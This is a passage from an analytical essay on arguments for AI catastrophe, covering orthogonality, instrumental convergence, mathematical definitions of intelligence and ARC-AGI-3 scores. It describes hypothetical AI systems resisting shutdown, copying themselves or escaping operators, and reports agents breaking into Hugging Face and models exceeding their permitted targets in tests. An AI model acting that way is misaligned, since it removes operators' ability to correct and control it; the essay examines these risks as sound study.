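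Some people do find the Tall Order plausible. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a machine millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goals. The essay gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of about 50%. Anyone who agrees has reason to worry less, but an even chance that reflection would make a superintelligent machine harmless only reduces a 10% risk to 5%.

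Reflection might not make a superintelligence harmless, either. Suppose the moral truth is that everyone should produce as much pleasure as possible. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point that a superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever feels pleasure most efficiently, which would not be human brains.

Müller and Cannon think a defender of the argument might have to give up on moral truth altogether and say that all goals are equally good. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he doubts moral realism and still argues about ethics almost daily. A reader in the online discussion accepts both moral realism and the orthogonality thesis, because a machine might know that making paperclips is wrong and make them anyway. Müller and Cannon do consider this possibility. A machine without moral motivation could still be strongly motivated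 to win at Go, but they move on to a machine that may have no motivation at all, and ask whether that would be dangerous.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against the orthogonality thesis without appealing to moral truth. It claims that intelligence and values are inseparable in living things, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Every intelligence may have values, but that would not establish which values a machine will have, and a machine with a strong interest in survival would not be easier to switch off.

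### From having a goal to seeking power

The argument also relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that a few instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, serve almost any final goal. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that people who argue for instrumental convergence combine three different claims. The first is that power would help an agent achieve most goals. The second is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue it. The third, which is much stronger, is that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An AI system might likewise have several goals that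 restrain one another.

As evidence, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model answered that it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the idea that such a machine would be too literal-minded to understand what people mean. It is weak evidence of how a system would act, because a system can recognise the right answer without being disposed to act on it, and Thorstad notes that a system planning to harm humanity would have no reason to say so.

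His strongest objection is to claims about permanent disempowerment, but operators can lose control of a system with much more limited goals. If a system copied itself elsewhere to finish a task and nobody could then shut it down, it would be out of control even if it did not aim to take over the world.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but warns that it may not predict much about what a system will do. Without knowing an agent's final goals, one cannot always tell which of its options gives it more power. For example, whether a seat in parliament gives someone more power than ten million pounds depends on what they want to do. He concludes that the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The argument is mostly concerned with such agents,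 but the systems that people can study now lack that chance, so the claim is least useful for predicting what they will do.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, raises an objection similar to Müller and Cannon's about the word "goal-directed". The usual argument is that advanced AI systems will probably be goal-directed, partly because such systems are useful, and that goal-directed systems will have reason to seize control of everything they can. Grace doubts that the word means the same thing in both claims. The second claim is plausible for a utility maximiser, a system that always does whatever it expects to score highest on one fixed measure of how good outcomes are. If one such system aims to make everything red and another aims to make everything a cube, red cubes could in principle satisfy both. But if either project might fail for lack of energy, the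 two systems would compete for it.

Useful systems need not be like this. Grace imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of rules of the form "if X, then do Y". It would reliably tidy the house, but it would not look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing would push it to pursue tidiness more single-mindedly. Customers might even prefer it, as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

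Some theorists argue that a system with inconsistent preferences will have reason to make them consistent, and so will drift towards utility maximisation. Grace agrees that there is some pressure of this kind but doubts that it always produces consistency. Her example is a system that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it tries to fix this by valuing oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular.

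Defenders of the usual case have replied that it needs only a weak sense of "goal-directed", in which a system fairly reliably brings about some objective. They argue that people will build such systems because they want the objectives achieved. Driving across town may not require inventiveness, but preventing all disease, which nobody can do yet, would require new methods, and many of those would involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Another reply, *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, treats each of the three main claims in Grace's outline as important to the conclusion and rates all three as likely.

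The undemanding definition fixes the shift in meaning, but it doesn't show that the new methods would be dangerous. New methods can be safe, as vaccination was when it was a new way to prevent disease. No definition of "goal-directed" can establish whether systems that solve very hard problems tend to do so by seizing resources. Researchers would have to study the systems to find out.

### Escape with and without reflection

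If Müller and Cannon are right that a generally intelligent machine could not have just any goal, disaster does not follow from the two premises. Their version of premise 1 also claims more than most people worried about AI do, because it says that superintelligent AI *would* be out of human control. When a reader pointed out that the usual claim is only that it *could* be, they replied that the argument might then have a different form. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects to a similar leap in premise 2, from the modest claim that a clever machine could in principle have almost any goal to an exaggerated idea of how likely a hostile one is.

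The risk could still be real even if the argument for it is invalid, and Müller and Cannon don't deny the risk. They conclude that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage through bad design or misuse, and they add that they may be wrong about the argument. A machine could also escape its operators' control before it reflected on ethics. One reader of their paper imagined a Go-playing machine that destroys all life, spends thirty million years proving theorems about Go, and only then notices that Go doesn't matter. Another suggested that a machine might reflect as a lawyer does, by building the best case for the position it already holds.

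Reflection could even cause operators to lose control. If a company tells a machine to make paperclips, and the machine decides on ethical grounds to restore wetlands instead and nobody can stop it, the company has lost control of it. Müller and Cannon offer some reason to hope that such a machine would treat people decently, but its operators still could not switch it off.

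## Attempts to define intelligence mathematically

AIXI-tl, which one of Müller and Cannon's readers offered as a counterexample, comes from a research programme that defines intelligence with an equation. It is a cut-down version of AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. Hutter and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, then turned the theory behind AIXI into a measure of intelligence. If the measure worked in practice, it would give forecasters the units they need for step 1 of the argument, the claim that machines will exceed people.

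### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed definitions by psychologists into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions. An environment is whatever the agent has to deal with, such as a game. After each action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins and the agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

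The formula adds up the agent's results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its universal intelligence. The sum, Σ, covers every environment μ that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so a simple environment has a low K. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. The weight is 1/8 for an environment with a 3-bit program and 1/1,024 for one with a 10-bit program.

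Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. They want their measure to favour agents that make the simpler guess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to making decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Nothing guarantees that the environments people care about are the ones with short programs.

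The formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because it fails at everything except chess, which it plays superbly. A crude program that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. The formula therefore separates narrow AI from general AI without anyone having to list the abilities that matter.

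For the same reason, universal intelligence is a poor warning sign. A program that was superb at breaking into computers but could do nothing else would score about as badly as Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter aren't sure how well people would score, either. They suggest that people may not be far ahead of some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. A machine might exceed people in universal intelligence and still be easy to switch off.

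### AIXI, and why nobody can compute the score

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. At each step it considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It then works out the average reward each course of action would bring, and takes the first step of the best one. It infers rules, such as those of chess, from what happens, without having to be told them.

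No computer can run AIXI, because AIXI depends on K, and no program can calculate K in every case. To find the shortest program that does a job, you would have to run all the shorter candidates to see what they do. Some of them never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which. You may keep finding shorter programs, but you usually cannot know that you have found the shortest. Universal intelligence also depends on K, so nobody can compute an agent's exact score. Even if K were known, running AIXI would require evaluating far more possible futures than any real machine could handle.

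Legg and Hutter think a definition can be good even if nobody can apply it exactly. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, although nobody can check for every pattern. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. To estimate an agent's intelligence, Legg and Hutter suggest generating programs at random, treating each as an environment and seeing how well the agent does. Legg and Veness (2011) took up this idea in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, though they admit that building a practical test is not straightforward.

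Nobody can compute a machine's universal intelligence score exactly, but a good estimate would be enough to compare two machines, just as a doctor can compare two patients' temperatures without knowing either exactly. However, a machine's universal intelligence has more than one true value, so it is unclear which value to estimate.

### How the choice of computer changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. To give K a definite value, Legg and Hutter have to choose a "reference machine", an idealised computer that in effect has its own programming language. An environment that takes three bits to describe on one machine may take five on another.

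Suppose there are only three environments: a maze, a card game and a market. Agent A is good at mazes, and agent B is good at the other two. (Real programs would be much longer than these.)

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | K and weight, first machine | K and weight, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2 (1/4) | 4 (1/16) |
| Card game | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 (1/8) | 2 (1/4) |
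| Market | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5 (1/32) | 3 (1/8) |

On the first machine, A scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.256. B scores 0.3/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.9/32, or about 0.203, so A is more intelligent. On the second machine, A scores 0.9/16 + 0.2/4 + 0.2/8, or about 0.131, and B scores 0.3/16 + 0.8/4 + 0.9/8, or about 0.331. B's score is now more than twice A's, although both agents behave as before.

A theorem limits how much K can change between machines. One machine can imitate another by running a translation program, so switching machines adds at most that program's length to any K. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a very long file. But universal intelligence uses K as an exponent, so even a 20-bit translation program can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine can change which of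 two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as people chose simple reference machines.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can affect AIXI, which uses the machine to decide which environments to expect. The paper constructs a machine that makes AIXI dogmatic about any chosen rule that a computer could follow, such as always turning left. On this machine, a very short program describes an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. AIXI treats environments with short programs as more likely, so it expects that a single right turn would probably end all future reward. It therefore keeps turning left and gets no evidence that this is false. It would break the rule only if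 it expected almost no reward from obeying. If the rule predicted only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI would do worse than someone guessing by tossing a coin.

Leike and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, prove that an AIXI with a bad enough reference machine can score as close as you like to the lowest possible universal intelligence. An AIXI with an ordinary machine can do just as badly if the test uses a bad one. Any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, scores as close as you like to the maximum for some choice of the test's machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only "a relative theory of intelligence".

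Nobody would choose these machines except to prove a point, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory test of which machines are natural. The physicist Markus Müller (not Cannon's co-author) tried to weight machines by how easily other machines can imitate them, but the calculation has no stable answer. Researchers could allow only machines with a short translator to some standard machine, but they would then have to choose the standard.

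These proofs show that the ranking can reverse, but not how often it would on machines that people might sensibly use. Researchers could also give universal intelligence a stable meaning by agreeing on one reference machine. That choice would be arbitrary, as the choice of the metre was, but changing the reference machine can reverse a ranking, whereas switching from metres to feet never changes which of two people is taller.

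A machine that did better than people in every environment would score higher than people whatever reference machine was used. Leike and Hutter prove that no such machine can exist if the environments include all the computable ones, because for any policy they can construct an environment that rewards it and punishes a rival for acting differently. Good set a similar standard for his ultraintelligent machine, which beats people at every intellectual activity, but he avoided this problem by counting only the activities of human beings.

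### What a high score would predict about control

Universal intelligence gives weak support for step 2 of the argument, that the more intelligent party can get its way, because it gives very little weight to any single, very complicated environment, such as a struggle between an AI system and its operators. If the shortest program for that environment had a million bits, the environment's weight would be 2^(−1,000,000), and an agent that failed completely there would lower its score by at most that amount. Two agents could therefore have practically the same universal intelligence even though only one would escape.

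Legg and Hutter give an example in which the intelligent choice leads to failure. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who answers "yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note, "yes" is clearly the intelligent answer, but in that round the man shoots anyone who says it. A less intelligent player who says "no" survives, so someone who bet on the more intelligent player would have lost.

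A high score would still be some evidence that an agent will learn quickly in a new environment, since it has done so in many others. But the score would not explain why the agent succeeds. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, so saying that an agent wins because of its universal intelligence only means that it wins because it is the sort of agent that tends to win. A chapter of Manning's *Safe Superintelligence* on Legg's work makes the same general complaint, that people mistake definitions for explanations.

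The mathematical model also leaves out much of what operators do to keep control. The agent and its environment only exchange signals, so nothing in the environment can inspect the agent's internals, edit it or restore an earlier version. Operators could not infer from a system's score whether the system would let them do these things.

Jebari and Lundborg, who argue that AlphaZero could not become a general agent, added the word "its" when quoting Legg and Hutter's definition, making intelligence the ability to achieve "its goals". They inferred that a machine with very specialised goals could be superintelligent about those goals without being general. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this misreads Legg and Hutter. In their formula, the environment sets the goal through the rewards it gives, so an agent must be able to achieve many different goals to score well. If only an agent's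 own goals counted, a rock whose goal was to behave like a rock would be superintelligent, as would an agent whose only goal was never to act.

Ngo is right about the definition. His correction also shows that operators can learn little from the definition about a system's tendencies. A high score means that a system is good at pursuing whatever its environment rewards, but operators want to know what it will pursue.

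### Optimisation power in bits

In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a measure that does use the system's own goals. He called it optimisation power. (Bostrom's growth equation uses the same phrase for the effort that goes into improving a system.) Take all the outcomes that could have happened, rank them by the system's preferences, and count how many are at least as good as the one it got. Then:

optimisation power = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

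If a system achieves an outcome in the best 1/1,024 of possible outcomes, its optimisation power is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. An outcome in the best 1/2,048 would be 11 bits. The measure is useful for describing systems that work very differently, because it depends only on how high their outcomes rank among the possible ones.

However, the number depends on how you count the outcomes. Suppose a robot prefers heads to tails and arranges ten coins in a row so that all show heads. Only one of the 1,024 possible arrangements is all heads, so the robot has exerted 10 bits. If you count only the number of heads, there are 11 possible outcomes, from none to ten, and the same robot has exerted about 3.5 bits. If you also care which way each coin's portrait points, there are far more outcomes, and the number changes again. Yudkowsky has to choose a list of outcomes and decide how much each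 one counts, just as Legg and Hutter had to choose a reference machine.

The choice of which outcomes to count matters a great deal for control. If the only possible outcomes are "still running" and "switched off", a system needs just 1 bit to avoid a shutdown. If you also count every position of every object in the building, it might exert thousands of bits by tidying a store cupboard. The number of bits doesn't show which outcomes were difficult or dangerous. Yudkowsky suggested dividing by the resources the system used, to get closer to what people mean by intelligence, but tidying a cupboard may also take few resources.

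Calculating optimisation power also requires knowing the system's preferences before seeing the outcome. Otherwise any outcome, however unlikely, could be called the system's goal, and a landslide would have enormous optimisation power. This requirement is easy to meet for Stockfish, because we know it is trying to win at chess. But operators worried about a hidden or unintended goal do not know the preferences that the calculation requires.

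### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares later described intelligence as prediction and steering. They argue on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that there is essentially one good way to score predictions, but that a system can steer skillfully toward any outcome.

Suppose an AI has to give probabilities for the colour of the sky, and its reward is whatever probability it gave to the right answer. If it estimates an 80% chance of blue and reports 80% blue and 20% grey, its average reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the last term.) But it would get 0.8 on average by reporting 100% blue, so this reward trains it to exaggerate its confidence.

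Scoring the AI by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome solves the problem. With logarithms to base 2, the honest forecast of 80% blue scores −0.72 on average, where a score closer to zero is better. A forecast of 90% blue averages −0.79, and one of 100% averages minus infinity, because the sky is sometimes grey and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Other scoring rules also reward honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the logarithm because it gives the same total whether you ask about the sky's colour and the wetness of the ground as one question or as two. For example, if the AI gives 80% to blue and then 50% to dry, it gives 40% to both together, and log 0.8 + log 0.5 = log 0.4.

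This is the most measurable part of any definition so far. Companies train language models by scoring their predictions of text with logarithms. But someone still has to choose the questions. If one forecaster is better at weather and another at share prices, which of them gets the better total score depends on how many questions cover each subject. The choice of questions has the same role as Legg and Hutter's weights.

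Yudkowsky and Soares say that two minds with the same information will tend to make the same predictions as they improve, because there is only one reality to predict. But two minds that are equally good at steering may still want opposite results, like equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war. To support this distinction between prediction and steering, they cite the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, from the mathematics of decision-making. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or behaves as if it had probabilities for what will happen and a "utility function", a set of numbers for how much it values each outcome. People can check the probabilities against events, but the theorem doesn't specify what the utility function should be.

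When developers make a system more capable, they can expect its predictions to become more accurate, but they have no similar reason to expect its aims to improve. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that there is also no simple score for how closely a system's aims match what people want. This argument clearly explains why greater intelligence would not correct a bad aim. It doesn't show how often training produces a bad aim, and the theorem is equally compatible with a system that wants to be switched off.

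Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a machine built only to predict would be safe if it were superhumanly good at it, since excellent prediction often requires theories, experiments and plans, which involve steering. They give the example of someone who realises, halfway through building an apparatus, that it needs stronger magnets. A machine that has to make discoveries in physics could plausibly need to steer in this way. But a weather model makes useful forecasts without collecting its own data, so whether a predictor needs to act depends on what it has to predict and what its operators give it.

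### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks no measure of performance fully captures intelligence, because developers can produce almost any amount of skill at a task by programming in knowledge of it or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and have the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent.

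His full formula averages over tasks and over the different courses that training might take. Each task contributes roughly:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

"Value" is how much people care about the task, and "skill" is the level the system has to reach. "Priors" are the relevant information the system starts with, and "experience" is the relevant new information it receives during training. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.6. If priors and experience add up to 0.3 for the first system and 1.2 for the second, the fractions are 0.6/0.3 = 2 and 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, so the first system gets four times as much credit.

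Generalisation difficulty measures how much the simplest solution that worked in training has to change to work in the test. Chollet gives an example with labelled points on a line. In training, the point at −0.75 is false and the point at 0.15 is true, so a simple program that answers "true" for anything above zero gets both right. The test point, at −0.1, is true, so that program fails. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. This should concern anyone who relies on Occam's razor as heavily as Legg and Hutter do, because the simplest rule that fit the training data was not the best one for the test.

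Chollet's formula shares some weaknesses with Legg and Hutter's. It also uses the lengths of shortest programs on a fixed machine, so nobody can compute it exactly, and it leaves people to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet openly accepts this, saying that his definition isn't the "one true" one and rejecting Legg and Hutter's attempt to place all intelligence on a single absolute scale. He thinks tasks that matter to humans are the only range that researchers can meaningfully test at present. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) places him with Legg and Hutter among the "realists", who treat intelligence as one universal capacity. That label fits his wish for a general test, but not his insistence on a human frame of reference.

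Researchers disagree about whether the definition should include efficiency. Legg and Hutter say that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They were referring to efficient use of computing resources, whereas Chollet means efficient use of information. Legg and Hutter's own measure also favours agents that learn quickly. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence, but probably not the whole of it.

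Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it both matter for control. A system that had learned to break into servers from millions of examples would not count as very intelligent under Chollet's definition, but it could still break into them. A system trying to escape might also meet defences it had never seen, and a fast learner would have a better chance against those. Chollet's definition is therefore closer than the others to the ability that would make a system hard to contain in unfamiliar circumstances. It doesn't cover whether a system would tend to try to escape. Chollet assumes that the system is trying to become skilled at its task and says he makes no attempt to model why.

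### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet based a set of puzzles on his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which became the ARC-AGI series. Each of the early puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The puzzles use no language or specialist knowledge. Chollet wanted them to require only ideas that humans seem to have from birth, such as objects that persist, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

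The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of games. Each is played on a 64-by-64 grid, and the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. *Schema* (2026), which describes a system for playing them, lists 25 public games, 55 that only the organisers use for testing and 55 reserved for a competition. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, said in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that it hoped to count the actions people and machines take and use those counts to compare how efficiently they learn.

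The score for a level is the human's number of actions divided by the machine's, squared. If a human needs 10 actions and the machine takes 100, the machine scores (10/100)², or 1%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the human standard at the launch as the second-best of ten first-time players, while *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's own paper, uses the "upper-median" player. The choice would affect the scores somewhat, but a standard that allowed twice as many actions would multiply a score by at most four.

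Scores have risen by far more than that. At the launch, the highest score among leading models was 0.37%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one test set-up and 99.9% under another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

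A model plays the game through software called a harness, which shows it the game and passes on its moves. The harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

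Memory made more difference than extra thinking. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none", 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports this and warns that people had been comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The warning is fair, but the headline is overstated, because Astra scored eight times as much as Sol on the Standard harness alone.

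Sol also improved with more memory. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI was surprised that Sol did so badly at these games, because it says the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. With retained reasoning and condensed conversations, Sol scored 38.3%. That is nearly five times 7.8%, rather than the three times in the title, so the two figures may not come from the same games. If OpenAI is right about the mathematics, Sol's official score was a poor predictor of what it could do on other tasks.

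Some kinds of help defeat the purpose of the test. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness that people had built by hand for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. In the terms of Chollet's formula, the harness had supplied priors. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses designed for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. That seems reasonable, since a general memory contains no clues about the games. By this rule, 62.7% and 99.9% are both legitimate scores, but each is a score for a model together with its harness.

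This matters to operators because they choose the harness. If a company tested Astra with the Standard harness and then released it with the adapter, customers would have a more capable system than the company had tested. Ability and opportunity are also hard to separate cleanly, since access to a memory changes what a system can do.

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not measure everything in Chollet's definition, because the test counts actions during the game, while his formula also counts what the system knew beforehand. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, although nobody has shown that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar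 way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader worry that a test built around one kind of puzzle may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

So the scores are good evidence that AI systems have become much better at working out unfamiliar games, and weaker evidence that they learn efficiently in general. They are hardly evidence of what a system will do with that ability. OpenAI measured that separately, after an incident in July 2026 in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra 0%. OpenAI designed the test and was announcing a product, so the zero doesn't mean that Astra would never exceed its authority elsewhere.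 But on these two tests, the system that was much better at the games also overstepped less often.

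## The view that intelligence is many abilities with no single scale

Chollet gave up on an absolute scale for intelligence but still wanted a score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any single score is arbitrary. If they are right, the prediction that machines will exceed people in intelligence has no definite meaning until somebody says which abilities count and how much.

### Strange intelligence

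Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The more kinds of goals and environments a system can handle, the more general its intelligence. Their definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they don't combine a system's results into a single score, because they see no correct way to sort and weight so many goals and environments. They suggest that if one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another formula that is about as plausible will always give a very different answer.

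Using people as the standard doesn't solve this. Apes presumably have general intelligence, although they can't spell, and people are helpless in the deep sea and can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that making sense of a cluttered room, solving word puzzles and grasping things with five fingers all draw on one capacity. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this obviously doesn't make the models as capable as people overall. IQ scores may correlate with other abilities in humans, but that doesn't mean they do in AI systems.

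They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence can be superhuman at one task and poor at another. Even within one subject, it can show great insight and also make mistakes that few people would make. GPT-5.6 Sol fits this description if OpenAI is right that it was strong at mathematics, since it did very badly at the ARC-AGI-3 games.

The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, calls such systems savants. She warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman might be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think savants are much more likely than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything. They argue that people will probably stay better at something as long as machines and brains work differently.

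If intelligence is many abilities with no single scale, neither a bizarre error nor a high score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, shows whether a system has general ability. An image classifier, a program that labels pictures, may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, and critics say such errors prove that it understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. They also cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues on imperceptibly altered pictures, which found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real patterns in the data that people can't see.

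An operator who sees a system miscount the letters in a word has learned little about whether it could find a flaw in the server's software. Failure at many different tasks would be better evidence that it could not. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept comparisons across many tasks, since they say chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

### Realists and pluralists

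Oldenburg and colleagues describe two camps in AI research, with many people between them. Realists think that intelligence is one universal capacity, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how nearly they attain it. Pluralists deny all three claims and think there are many intelligences, each of which makes sense only in its own surroundings. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions. This works well on featureless sand but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Realists reply that ants and people use different methods to solve the same problem of finding a path, and pluralists answer that only an outside observer sees a single problem there.

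The two camps draw opposite conclusions from the same results. Larger language models do better at many tasks, and realists see this as progress towards general intelligence. A 2023 paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, called GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of it. Pluralists see only improvement on particular benchmarks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes a remark that likens such claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. When a model fails at planning, realists look for a missing component, while pluralists take the failure as a sign that the model works quite differently from a human mind.

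Realists and pluralists also disagree about sudden jumps in ability. Realists may see them as the arrival of a new kind of reasoning, while pluralists point out that a pass mark can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to pass a test, and its errors are independent. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it passes about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it passes about 60%.

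Oldenburg and colleagues connect each view with a different attitude to risk. Realists tend to worry about superintelligence, look for universal ways to control it, and want regulators to focus on general capability. Pluralists tend to worry about particular uses of AI, such as biased decisions in criminal justice, and want rules for each use. The paper gives the EU's AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach, though the Act also regulates general-purpose models. But neither view implies the attitude associated with it. For example, someone who believes abilities are entirely separate can still fear a system that is extremely good at breaking into computers.

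If pluralism counts every successful way of coping with one's surroundings as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues openly accept this awkward consequence and suggest that other properties would be more useful, such as how dangerous one agent is to another. A cat is dangerous to a mouse but not to a horse, so danger doesn't put all agents in a single order either. For Chilson and Schwitzgebel, the word "intelligence" can still distinguish between agents, because they allow degrees of generality. A person can achieve more kinds of goals than a chess program, even if we can't count how many more.

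### A score made from ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by scoring ten abilities separately and then adding up the results. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. Each ability is worth 10%, so a system that matches such an adult in all ten scores 100%.

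| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Keeping information in mind and updating it | 2% | 4% |
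| Long-term memory storage | Retaining what it has just learned | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
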